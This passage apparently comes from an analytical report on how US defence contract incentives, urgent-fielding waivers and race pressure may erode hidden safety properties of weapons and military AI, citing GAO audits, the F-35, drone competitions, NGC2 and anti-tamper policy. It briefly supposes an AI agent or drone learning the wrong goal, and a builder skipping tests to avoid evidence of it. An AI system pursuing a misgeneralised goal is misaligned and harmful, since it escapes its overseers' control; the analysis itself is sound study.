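MCAS responded to a false reading as its designers had programmed it to, whereas the coin-seeking agent had learned the wrong goal. The failure was mainly one of controllability, because the pilots could not correct the system in a rare situation and did not know enough about it to stop it in time. Boeing could respond with specific changes, such as using both sensors and preventing repeated activation, but it is much harder to specify the change that would make a trained drone pursue the right target over a flooded town.

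The 2016 redesign has a closer parallel in military AI. An army might approve a program that only suggests targets, then let a later version choose them while still relying on tests of the first. As with MCAS, the same mistake could do more damage in the later version.

Boeing had a troubling test result and did not pass it on. A drone builder that only suspects its system has learned the wrong goal can avoid having such a result by not running the test. Investigators might then find no record like the one from 2012, even if the commercial pressure had been the same.

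## What defence contracts and programme targets reward

Southwest's contract gave Boeing a financial reason to avoid simulator training. Similarly, whenever a defence ministry signs a contract or sets a programme's targets, it decides which results will earn money or credit. In the drone example, those results are *m*, the measured performance. US contract terms show what the government counts as *m*.

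### How contractors earn a profit

On many large weapons programmes, the US government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, which is the contractor's profit. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes two kinds of fee that vary with performance.

An *award fee* depends on judgement. A board of officials rates the contractor, typically twice a year, on matters such as quality, timeliness and management, and a senior official decides how much to pay. An *incentive fee* usually follows a formula. If the contractor finishes below the target cost, its fee rises by an agreed share of the saving, and if it overruns, the fee falls. Some contracts also tie fees to delivery dates or measurable performance, such as a missile's range.

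The government can also tie money to a milestone. On one missile-defence contract, the contractor would earn $25 million for a successful test flight and owe a $15 million credit if the missile missed. If the chance of success is *p*, the contractor's expected payment is 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) million dollars, which is positive when *p* is above 37.5 percent. The payment depends only on whether the missile hits. Performance-based payments are also tied to agreed events, but they are mostly instalments of the price and help the contractor's cash flow more than its profit.

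Prototype agreements are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. If the military chose the developer competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can award the developer the larger production contract without a new competition.

| Payment | What releases it | What the government sees at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Award fee | A board's rating | Reports, meetings and recent progress |
| Incentive fee | A formula | Cost, delivery date or measured performance |
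| Milestone payment | An agreed event | Whether the event happened |
| Production order after a prototype | A successful prototype project | Demonstrations and users' reactions |

Officials could write tamper resistance into any of these, but they would need some evidence of it on the day they pay.

### Fees for disappointing programmes

In 2005 GAO examined 93 contracts, drawn from 597 with award or incentive fees. It estimated that the median contractor received 90 percent of the available award fee, and that the Department of Defense paid about $8 billion in such fees whether or not programmes met their goals. Contractors received 70 percent or less of the available fee in only 9 percent of evaluation periods. On about half of the award-fee contracts, officials moved unearned money into later periods, giving contractors another chance to earn an estimated $669 million.

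One satellite system's contractor received 74 percent of the award fee even though the system's development cost had nearly doubled. The F-35 fighter's main contractor was on course for 100 percent despite a 30 percent rise in development cost, because the programme kept every unearned dollar available to earn later. Congress later cut the F-35 budget by almost $65 million in one year because of these carried-over fees, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*.

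These findings count against the argument about hidden safety, because a contractor that receives nearly the whole fee whatever the outcome has little reason to shift effort towards measured work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the fee is close to a fixed payment, which should not draw effort away from hidden work.

Earlier research that GAO reviewed found that winning future contracts can motivate a company more than extra profit does. The award-fee criteria favoured what officials could easily observe. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management, including how responsive the contractor was and whether it submitted data on time. Officials believed that fees had improved performance on 77 percent of contracts, but the department had collected no data to check this.

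The US Department of Defense sometimes tied award fees to results. After restructuring its airborne laser weapon programme, it made the award fee depend on a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor had earlier earned 95 percent of its fees despite delays and rising costs, but it missed the date and received none of the $73.6 million available.

### Paying for late F-35s

The F-35 programme has let Lockheed Martin earn on-time fees for late aircraft. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), the company delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before. On some earlier production lots, it could earn part of its on-time fee for aircraft up to 60 days late, and it earned a large share of the fee. When officials saw that the company would miss most of the on-time fee on a later lot, they redirected more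 than $100 million to software laboratories and a similar sum to repairs, hardware and test equipment.

Lockheed Martin replied that deliveries had improved in 2025 (KERA News, 2025). The company had delivered 80 aircraft by May, but 74 of them had been due in 2023 or 2024.

In 2024 the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, delivered all 123 of its engines late. It still earned between 37 and 78 percent of the available fees on three production lots, because it did well on quality tests and kept assembly time short. The reward for short assembly time alone outweighed the penalties for lateness.

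GAO also found that the programme office knew little about the overall risk from defects in its aircraft. In March 2025, 475 of 830 major departures from the contract's specifications were still unresolved. Some involved parts that cracked early or did not work as intended. Officials told GAO that most were low risk, but they had no data to support this because the details were spread across hundreds of documents that nobody had assessed together. So a buyer can have the records of a safety problem and still miss it when deciding what to pay.

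None of this shows that race pressure was a factor. GAO blamed late parts and immature software for most of the recent delays, and the rewards for speed did not make the work go faster.

### The AI strategy of January 2026

In November 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced reforms that made speed of delivery the organising principle of US weapons buying. He put groups of related programmes under portfolio acquisition executives, who can give up some performance to field a weapon sooner.

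Two months later he set out a similar approach for AI in a strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself. He wrote that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future". The memo creates seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including one to develop AI agents that help manage battles. Project leaders must demonstrate progress to two senior officials every month, and the first users must demonstrate each system within six months, by early July 2026.

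The department's AI office must report on each project's "deployment velocity" and rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Companies that supply AI models will compete partly on whether the department can deploy their latest model within 30 days of its public release. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. A monthly board can waive requirements not set by statute.

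Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He did not define alignment. The word probably has its usual technical meaning, since the passage is about deploying AI, but he may have meant something looser.

The memo is strong evidence that competition raises the reward for visible results, but weaker evidence that anybody has cut hidden safety work. Hegseth names the risk and accepts it, so this is not a case of a buyer failing to notice a risk. In the drone example, his judgement corresponds to a rise in *B*, the value of measured performance to the army. But he makes it in advance, for every system, without saying how large either risk is.

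The memo calls for "secure" development of office agents but sets no metric for resistance to misuse, goal stability or controllability, though its classified annexes might. Usage figures would reveal some faults, since soldiers tend to abandon a tool that often fails, but they reveal little about a tool that fails once a year. The department can commission a measure of a less obvious quality when it wants one. For example, the memo gives the AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for whether models answer objectively, and makes those benchmarks a main criterion for buying models.

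The 30-day target also limits what testers can learn. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need 30,000 trials without a failure, or 1,000 a day for a month. Automated tests of a language model can easily run at that rate, but exercises with soldiers cannot.

### The drone competitions of 2026

The Drone Dominance Program is a $1.1 billion plan to buy cheap one-way attack drones through four competitions called Gauntlets. The Department of War hopes a public leaderboard will create "fierce commercial competition" and help lower the price of a drone from $5,000 to about $3,000.

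In the first Gauntlet, in February and March 2026, soldiers trained on each drone for two hours and then attacked fixed targets. The targets were up to 6.6 miles away in the open and up to 1.2 miles away in a congested urban setting, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. The score, out of 100, also included the soldiers' opinions. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports that they considered how usable and practical each drone was, and that officials assessed the makers' production capability. Skycutter, a British company, won with 99.3 points.

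According to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*, the competition did not include jamming, and an optional night strike did not affect the ranking. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) disagrees, attributing Skycutter's strong result to jamming that cut its rivals' radio links. DroneXL (2026) supports Defense Daily, reporting that jamming and the loss of GPS would come in the second round.

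If so, the department had ordered 20,000 drones by June before the competition had tested any of them against jamming. Skycutter's drone was still well protected, because its pilot steers it through a fibre-optic cable up to 20 kilometres long, so there is no radio link to jam. The cable also carries a high-resolution picture, which may help the pilot aim. If it does, the cable is an example of the case where *g* is negative and one piece of engineering serves both purposes.

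The second Gauntlet, in August, tested much more. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* describes attacks from 15 kilometres, night runs, and separate lanes where drones faced electronic warfare and live counter-drone systems. According to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the department now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

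The first round did not test resistance to jamming, but the evaluation included it within six months. This looks more like staged testing than erosion. Officials had also acknowledged that the first leaderboard was a "snapshot" of how the invited companies performed on particular missions.

Neither round's reported scoring covered what an enemy could learn from a captured drone or whether the enemy could turn it against its owner. Goal stability matters less as long as a person steers these drones to the target, but the department describes the 200,000 it wants by 2027 as "artificial intelligence-enabled".

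The rush to buy did not guarantee fast delivery either. By June, Neros, which came second, had shipped all 2,400 drones in its order, while the nine other companies with orders had shipped about 560 between them. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, blames the slow deliveries on a lack of parts.

### A very high risk prototype

The Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In July 2025 the US Army chose a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, to build a prototype for one division. The agreement was worth $99.6 million and gave the team 11 months, according to *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* (Minadeo, 2025).

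BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract. The company later publicised an exercise in Colorado in which soldiers using the system fired 26 live artillery missions.

On 5 September, shortly before that exercise, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal assessment of it. According to Stone's Reuters report, the Army could not control which users saw which data, see what they were doing, or verify that the software was secure. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain access that nobody could detect.

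Anduril called the assessment "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform, according to Reuters. Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army said it had mitigated the risks. The Army's chief information officer said engineers had resolved most problems within days or weeks but one application still needed work, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. These replies are plausible for an early prototype, but they all come from organisations with a stake in the programme.

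This case comes closest of the US cases here to supporting the strong claim. Within one month, the prototype passed a visible test and failed a hidden one, and the failure involved both resistance to misuse and controllability. However, no safety property had declined, because the system was only weeks old and its security controls may have been unfinished. These accounts also do not show that anyone postponed the controls because of a foreign rival.

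The fifth premise also did not hold here, because an official inside the Army had the access and authority to supply the missing signal. The leak then gave investors the same signal, and Palantir's shares closed 7.5 percent lower that Friday. The Army expanded the prototype in 2026 and tested it again that July at a large exercise in California. The headline of *Army leaders*, the U.S. Army's article about that exercise, describes NGC2 as "ready to scale".

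### The case for speed

A weapon that arrives late can also cost lives, because soldiers have to fight without it. Suppose a new drone would save *s* lives a month, and *t* more months of testing would lower the chance of a disaster by Δ*p*. If the disaster would kill *L* people, testing saves more lives than it costs when

Δ*p*·*L* > *s*·*t*

Suppose a drone would save 10 lives a month, and three months of tests would cut the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points. Delaying the drone for the tests would lose 30 lives. If the disaster would kill 200 people, the tests would save 10 lives on average, so the army should field the drone now. But if a single flaw would let an enemy redirect the whole fleet and kill 2,000 people, the tests would save 100 lives on average, so the army should wait.

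Hegseth is in effect claiming that the right-hand side is always larger. That is more plausible during a war than in peacetime, when *s* is close to zero and speed helps mainly through deterrence, which is hard to measure. It is also more plausible for a cheap drone with a human pilot than for software that every division shares.

Early use can also bring Δ*p*·*L* to the army's attention sooner, by exposing faults while they are still cheap to fix. The Army learned about NGC2's weak controls when only a prototype existed, and if its account is right, most repairs took weeks. The F-35 programme shows what can happen when faults are found late. Officials attributed many of its unresolved defects to the decision to start production before development had finished. But early use mainly exposes faults that ordinary use triggers, such as a screen that freezes during an exercise. An intruder who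 leaves no trace will go unnoticed unless somebody looks for him.

### Paying for a property that nobody can see yet

None of the contracts described here pays directly for resistance to misuse, goal stability or controllability, but some pay for qualities that become visible soon after delivery. GAO notes that the F-35 programme pays fees for aircraft with fewer defects in their first 90 days. The programme also withholds about $5 million for each aircraft that arrives unable to fight, and releases part of the money when Lockheed Martin meets conditions such as showing that the weapons work.

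Common faults show up within a 90-day window, but a fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights is very unlikely to appear on a given aircraft in that time.

An intercontinental ballistic missile contract that GAO reviewed in 2005 came closest to paying for a hidden property. It let the government take back award fees from earlier periods if it later discovered deficiencies in performance. A clawback gives the contractor a reason to care about faults that nobody can see at the time of payment. If the contractor could save *c* by skipping hidden work, and the government would discover this and recover *F* with probability *q*, the work is worth doing when *q*·*F* > *c*. If the work costs $1 million and the chance of discovery is 1 percent, the government would have to be able to recover more than $100 million.

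A clawback therefore works best alongside tests that raise *q*, and a contract can require those tests before fielding. In 2005, contracting officials told GAO that the department had few ways to share such terms outside the local offices that devised them.

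## Urgent fielding and the reviews it skips

A defence ministry can require tests in a contract and later decide it cannot wait for them. The US military has formal procedures for such cases, which specify who may shorten or postpone a test. These procedures get weapons to soldiers sooner, but they also loosen some of the checks that might reveal a hidden flaw.

### From a commander's request to the field

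An urgent purchase usually starts with a combatant commander, an officer who runs US operations in one region or field. Under the Department of Defense directive *Rapid Fulfillment of Combatant Commander Urgent Operational Needs* (2022), the commander sends a request to the Joint Staff, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff validates it after considering how leaving the need unmet would affect the mission and US troops. A coordinating office then assigns the need to a service or agency that can field a solution within two years. The services are to favour speed and "accept reasonable risk" in cost, performance, training and other matters. They may not hold back a partial solution while they develop a better one.

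A companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2019), governs the purchase. It was still in force in December 2025, when the Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) supplemented it with Air Force rules. The service appoints a programme manager and a decision authority, the official who approves each stage. The manager identifies the smallest set of testable performance requirements that would adequately reduce the gap, documents the safety risks of each option, and estimates the risk to the commander if nothing arrives in time. The decision authority can then approve waivers of regulations and, where appropriate, of statutes.

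Urgent programmes generally do not need a normal master plan for testing, and usually have a short plan for one assessment before deployment instead. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who runs the Pentagon's independent office for judging weapons tests, monitors every urgent programme but approves test plans only for those the office selects. The services approve the other plans.

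The assessment has to cover safety and survivability as well as performance, but the service can deploy a system with unfixed faults, including safety faults. The decision authority consults the users and chooses which risks to accept, and the troops receive a list of known hazards. Software also needs security approval, but interim approval is enough.

Soldiers can often work around a hazard they know about, so this is a reasonable way to handle known faults. It doesn't protect them from faults that the shorter test missed, because nobody can put those on the list.

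After deployment, an operational test organisation assesses the system in the field if practical. Otherwise, the manager can rely on user feedback. Within a year, the service appoints an official to review the system's performance, its accidents and the long-term need for it. The official recommends scrapping the system, keeping it for the current conflict, or turning it into a regular programme. This review mainly catches faults that ordinary use exposes.

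In the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a training team says that an 80 percent solution within two months is much more valuable than a 95 percent solution in two years. That is often true when the missing 20 percent is range or speed, because the soldiers know what they lack. If the missing part is resistance to tampering, they may believe they have the whole solution.

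### Releasing equipment to soldiers

The U.S. Army has a further step called materiel release, a decision that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable enough to give to soldiers. By 2004, its regulations included a separate urgent release. The Army's test command also issues a safety confirmation, which, according to *Safety Verification*, reports the testers' findings and states whether a system meets its specified safety requirements. It might not cover a danger that nobody had specified.

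In July 2026 the Army replaced its release process. Portfolio acquisition executives, who are responsible for delivering equipment, now also decide when to release it (McCallum, 2026, *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*). This makes it clear who is accountable for a bad release, but it also means that the official who judges whether a drone is ready is under pressure to deliver it.

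The policy also changes how programmes choose their requirements. They used to start with a long list and had to justify removing anything from it. Now they start with a library of possible requirements and add those they consider relevant, so somebody has to think of including each test. The change could matter a great deal for a hidden property, because a programme may have no reason to suspect a problem.

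The Army tested the new process in a six-month pilot of 26 programmes, with a control group. One programme fielded its drones more than eight months sooner. Participants reported less paperwork, faster decisions and better cooperation with safety and test staff. McCallum, who leads materiel release for the Army, calls the pilot a clear success and says it preserved safety, but he gives no figures for accidents or faults found later. Six months would also be too short to reveal a rare failure. However, he says many of the old requirements duplicated work done elsewhere, and the Army's safety office and test command helped design the replacement.

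### Waivers for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Only four officials may request a waiver: the under secretaries for policy, for acquisition and sustainment, and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The directive does not define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver can last.

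The waiver covers the two reviews and the list of things reviewers must verify, but the separate duties to test the weapon rigorously, protect it against tampering and review its legality still apply. So the three senior officials no longer have to verify the required tamper protection before fielding, though DOT&E may still examine it if the programme is under its oversight.

Little is publicly known about how the Pentagon has used this power. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* quotes a spokesperson saying in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The article infers that either no programme had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. The first explanation is plausible because the directive exempts many defensive systems and the most advanced autonomous weapons were still experimental. When campaigners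 asked about past reviews in early 2023, they were told only that the Pentagon could not comment on specific weapons. Neither answer shows that anybody has granted a waiver.

*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which Congress has since passed as part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon, though some of this can go in a classified annex. The committees will learn that a review was skipped but not what it would have found, and the weapon may already be in use by then.

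Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 created a broader power by letting a monthly board waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to fast fielding. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so on paper the board might be able to waive even the testing duties that the directive's own waiver leaves in place. It is unclear whether Hegseth intended this. Congress might not have to be notified, because the notification law covers waivers "under" the directive and a waiver from the board might not count as one. The board cannot waive the laws that require operational and live-fire tests, but those apply mainly to large programmes.

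### A price for saying no

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the use of counter-drone systems, which detect, jam or shoot down drones. It covers military bases, critical infrastructure and other sites in the US (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). According to the department's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, officials who approve these systems must treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request must document the reason and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon body that leads counter-drone work. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

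Officials are to give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

Hegseth later issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, the copy tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The correction removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate a review before fielding, and routed completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

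A simple model shows how these rules could affect an official's decision. Suppose refusing a request costs the official *k* in paperwork and trouble with superiors. Approving it costs nothing unless the system has a serious flaw, which has probability *p*, and somebody later discovers the flaw and traces it to the approval, which has probability *q*. The official would then suffer a penalty *F*. An official who cares only about these costs refuses when

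*p*·*q*·*F* > *k*

Let *p* be 0.1 and *F* be 100. If the suspected flaw would show up quickly, *q* might be 0.9, so the expected penalty for approving the system is 9. If the flaw would probably stay hidden, *q* might be 0.05, so the expected penalty is 0.5. When the penalty for refusing is 0.1, the official refuses in both cases. If a new policy raises that penalty to 2, the official still refuses the system with the visible flaw but approves the one with the hidden flaw. The strong claim predicts this order, although here it results from the approving official's incentives rather than the builder's.

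The model also shows why Hegseth might want such a policy. When officials face almost no penalty for refusing equipment, they can block something useful to avoid a tiny risk to their careers, while troops on an undefended base bear the consequences. The memo penalises that delay. But officials are still as unlikely as before to be penalised for a hidden flaw, and requiring tests that show low risk doesn't help if the tests cannot reveal the flaw.

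The memo has other limits. The press release says the memo does not authorise compromises to the safety of the public or service members. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, delivering a system does not count as success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely. In April 2026, before Hegseth signed the memo, the DoW Office of Inspector General began evaluating how the services follow the task force's guidance (*Project Announcement*, 2026). The evaluation will not necessarily check whether the guidance itself is safe.

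The ban on repeat safety reviews makes sense for a jammer whose hardware and software stay the same. Retraining a system that learns from data can change its behaviour even if its hardware and use stay the same. The system then gets a repeat review only if somebody decides that the new version creates a new risk, which may be hard to know without the review.

The memo was a response to drone flights over US bases and the spread of cheap drones, so it is better evidence of urgency than of a race between states. It also shows that a government can change the incentives of the people who check weapons without repealing any testing requirement.

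### Predator's unencrypted video

The Predator drone began as a demonstration project in 1994 and was flying over the Balkans by 1995. It sent live video to its operators, some of it over unencrypted links. In *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones*, a December 2009 Wall Street Journal article, Gorman, Dreazen and Cole reported that militants in Iraq had recorded this video with software that cost about $26. US troops discovered the problem in 2008, when they found drone footage on a captured militant's laptop. Officials said they had no evidence that the militants could control the drones or interfere with their flights.

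The same officials said the government had known about the weakness since the Bosnia campaign in the 1990s but had assumed local enemies would not know how to exploit it. At least some of those responsible for the Predator could therefore see the weakness, so it was not strictly a hidden safety property. They misjudged the enemy's skill. The Patriot's poor identification equipment was likewise a known fault that nobody had fixed.

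Adding encryption also meant upgrading much of the network as well as the drones, and an open signal was easy to share with ground troops who had simple receivers. In the multitask model, *g* was positive, because work on protecting the video competed with getting more of it to soldiers. Commanders could see the benefit of live video every day, but they could not tell from their screens when someone had intercepted it.

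The history gives moderate support to the weak claim, provided that wartime demand counts as pressure. There is no sign that the links were left open because of a rival's drones. The history also doesn't show visible reliability holding up while security declined. In 2001, DOT&E reported that the Predator had proved neither operationally effective nor suitable in its tests, but the Air Force used it in Afghanistan anyway. It was soon in great demand because even a drone with many faults was better than no view of the ground.

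### Mine-resistant vehicles

In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq made an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles with high, V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts from below. Roadside bombs were killing troops in Humvees, whose flat floors absorbed much of the blast. The Pentagon did not start buying the mine-resistant vehicles in large numbers until 2007, when Defence Secretary Robert Gates made them its top purchasing priority. An urgent-need procedure does not guarantee speed, and this delay probably led to more deaths.

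The Pentagon then moved quickly, keeping the requirements simple, ordering from several manufacturers and starting production before it had finished testing. The vehicles protected their crews well against bombs but were heavy and tended to tip over. The Associated Press reported in 2008 that nearly 40 of 66 accidents over about seven months had involved a rollover, often where a road edge gave way. In 2009, GAO reported that problems with reliability, mobility and safety had required repairs after production and changes in how troops used the vehicles.

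Defence officials credited MRAPs with saving thousands of lives. Rohlfs and Sullivan disputed this in their 2012 Foreign Affairs article, *The MRAP Boondoggle*. They found that armoured Humvees had saved lives compared with unarmoured ones, but that replacing armoured Humvees with MRAPs prevented few further deaths. Others challenged their analysis, partly because commanders may have sent the better-protected vehicles on the most dangerous routes. Even so, the case for rushing some form of protection to Iraq was strong.

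Rollovers are a safety problem that is easy to detect. A test driver can measure how easily a vehicle tips, and troops soon noticed that these vehicles rolled over. The Pentagon could therefore add training and repairs within a couple of years.

### When the visible part fails first

Some rushed programmes don't fit the strong claim, because they failed at tasks that everyone was watching.

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents in US Navy tests of drone boats. In one, off California, a software fault stalled a boat, and another hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain overboard. The Navy was under competitive pressure, since it wanted these boats quickly in large part because of China. Yet the boats failed at basic navigation and control, and their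 unobservable safety properties may have been better or worse.

Missile defence is an older example. In 2002 the Pentagon exempted it from many normal purchasing rules, and President George W. Bush ordered an initial system into service by 2004, partly because of North Korea's missiles. Crews placed the first interceptors in Alaska in July 2004. In tests that December and the following February, the interceptor did not leave its silo.

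These failures are consistent with the worked example in which haste raises costs but not the reward for visible results, so both kinds of effort fall equally. They also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a new system may be bad at everything at first, and its builder has no established reliability to protect. The strong claim is more plausible for a later version of a weapon that already works, as with the redesign of the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

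The two kinds of failure also differ in how long they last. After the drone boat accidents, the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with a company that supplied some of the control software. The Predator's video links stayed open for more than a decade after officials learned of the weakness. Wired reported in 2012 that at most half of the Predator and Reaper fleet had fully encrypted transmissions. This difference supports the claim that rushed programmes repair visible faults sooner. It is weaker evidence that they cut hidden properties first.

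Even that claim has exceptions. The government kept installing interceptors after the two failed launches because it wanted some defence in place and no enemy attack had tested whether they worked. Weapons kept in silos can fail publicly, but they aren't used often enough to produce the daily record of successes and failures that would force their owners to fix them.

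## Protecting drones against capture and tampering

The Predator's open video links let militants watch its footage. An enemy who recovers a whole drone can learn much more, because he has its parts, its software and plenty of time. Engineers call slowing him down *anti-tamper protection*. The US Department of Defense directive that governs it, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), defines it as engineering meant to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical information in a weapon. Without it, an enemy could more easily develop countermeasures, copy the technology or alter the system.

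In the strike drone, protection might cover the design of the guidance electronics, the software that picks targets, the keys that encrypt the radio link and any images the camera has stored. The GAO's two general examples of protection techniques are encrypting software and coating chips so that they are hard to take apart. It notes that such techniques will not stop a determined enemy, so the buyer is paying to delay one.

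*The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* (Huber and Scott, 1999) gives two examples of why that time matters. In 1915 a German pilot lost his way in bad weather, and the French captured him along with his aircraft, whose machine gun could fire between the propeller blades. The Allies soon copied and improved the mechanism, and Germany lost its advantage. Huber and Scott also imagine a future war in which a drone crashes and the enemy recovers one of its missiles undamaged. The enemy could then read the missile's software and adjust his jammers to defeat every other missile of that type.

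Protection against tampering doesn't improve a drone's score in a flight test, and any extra parts add weight. Huber and Scott warn that protection can also complicate maintenance, since measures that keep an enemy out of a component can obstruct a technician too. The protection can be tested, but somebody has to pay skilled people to try to break in.

### What auditors found in 2004 and 2008

In 1999 the Pentagon told the armed services to start using anti-tamper techniques. That year Huber, an Air Force officer, and Scott, a missile analyst, wrote that programme managers had had little motivation to use them, and that many would not address tampering unless their formal requirements mentioned it.

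GAO interviewed officials from 17 programmes in 2003 and studied six in depth. It found that managers treated protection as an added requirement, usually without separate funding. It did not name the programmes, but it reported cost estimates for several of them.

| Programme | Estimated cost of protection | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade of an existing system | $31 million, a 10 percent rise in total unit cost | Officials feared that the largest buyer would order fewer |
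| Programme short of money | $56 million, a 10 percent rise in budget | The manager waited for separate funding before starting |
| Programme that changed its contract | $12.5 million, after the contractor first estimated $35 million | Protection contributed to a six-month delay |
| Programme that might export its system | $87 million for two technologies, about half of it for testing | Officials would add protection only if the system was approved for export |

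Adding protection late cost more. One programme had just received approval to begin development when the 1999 policy appeared. Its officials thought it was too late to add protection, so they obtained an interim waiver and planned to protect the system only if they could export it. In another programme, the team applying a protective coating did not coordinate with the other engineers, and nobody discovered until just before production that the coating made the system malfunction. The programme then received a temporary waiver to run an early test without the coating, so the test could not show how well the weapon would work with it.

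Managers were also unsure what to protect. The Pentagon's handbook called a technology critical if its compromise would reduce combat effectiveness, shorten a system's useful life in combat or significantly change the programme. One manager listed 400 critical technologies, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. Two others said they had none, until a committee that reviews exports of stealth technology told them to reconsider. No organisation could see every programme's choices. The central anti-tamper office had two full-time staff and a budget of about $8 million a year.

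When GAO returned to the subject in a 2008 report, the office had four staff and had produced a guidebook and an online course, but the department still had no formal instruction on how to carry out the policy. One official told GAO that managers might disregard the existing memos because they were so broad, and others said that reviewers did not always ask about protection. Four of five programmes with experience of choosing protective measures had trouble deciding how much protection was enough. Programmes that chose too little might have to add more later, which could raise costs and impair performance.

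GAO did not judge whether any programme's protection was good enough. The reviews are strong evidence that managers found the work difficult and often put it off, but we can't tell from them how many weapons an enemy could have exploited.

### The policy since then

In July 2008 the Department of Defense issued an instruction that called for a shared database, training and earlier identification of what needed protection. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting “Critical Program Information” Within DoD*, the instruction also required the inspector general to develop a system of periodic inspections and publish an annual report.

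GAO counted three of its five recommendations from 2004 as implemented because of that instruction. The department had not set up continuing checks on whether generic techniques were useful, or worked out whether the anti-tamper office had enough people and money. GAO also closed its 2008 recommendation for clear departmentwide direction while the manual meant to provide it was unfinished. At the time, the department expected to complete the manual by October 2013.

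The written requirements of the 2015 directive go further. They cover urgent programmes as well as ordinary ones, and each service must have people from outside a programme evaluate that programme's protection. These evaluators could give the buyer of a drone information about its protection that the buyer otherwise lacks, although they may still work for the same service. The directive requires only protection that is cost-effective and based on risk, so a manager can decide that a particular drone does not need it.

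An August 2026 copy of the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* lists the directive as still in force, last changed in December 2020. Hegseth's monthly board might be able to waive it, like Directive 3000.09. Funding has grown. The U.S. Air Force, which runs the central office, recorded $37.3 million for it in 2018 and requested $47.2 million for 2020. These budgets may cover more kinds of work than the $8 million of 2004, so they don't show how much better protected any weapon is.

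### The RQ-170 and its copies

In December 2011 Iranian forces captured an RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, in north-eastern Iran. The US government at first denied Iran's account, but President Barack Obama later acknowledged that the drone was American and asked for it back.

It is less clear how the drone came down. Iran says its cyberwarfare unit took control of the drone and landed it. Early Western reports said Iran had shot it down, while American officials blamed a malfunction, and outside analysts have doubted that Iran could have taken control. If Iran's account is true, the drone failed to resist hijacking in flight. If it malfunctioned, the capture tested only whatever protection was inside it. According to Huber and Scott, US policy is to acknowledge that weapons contain such protection but not describe it, so outsiders cannot judge how well it worked.

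Iran later built two drones based on the RQ-170, and both first flew in 2014. The Simorgh is a jet-powered version that can carry guided missiles. The Saeqeh is smaller and substantially different, and some versions have piston engines. The two drones are good evidence that Iran learned from the airframe, but not that it read the American software or reproduced the sensors and stealth materials, which are harder to copy than a flying wing's shape.

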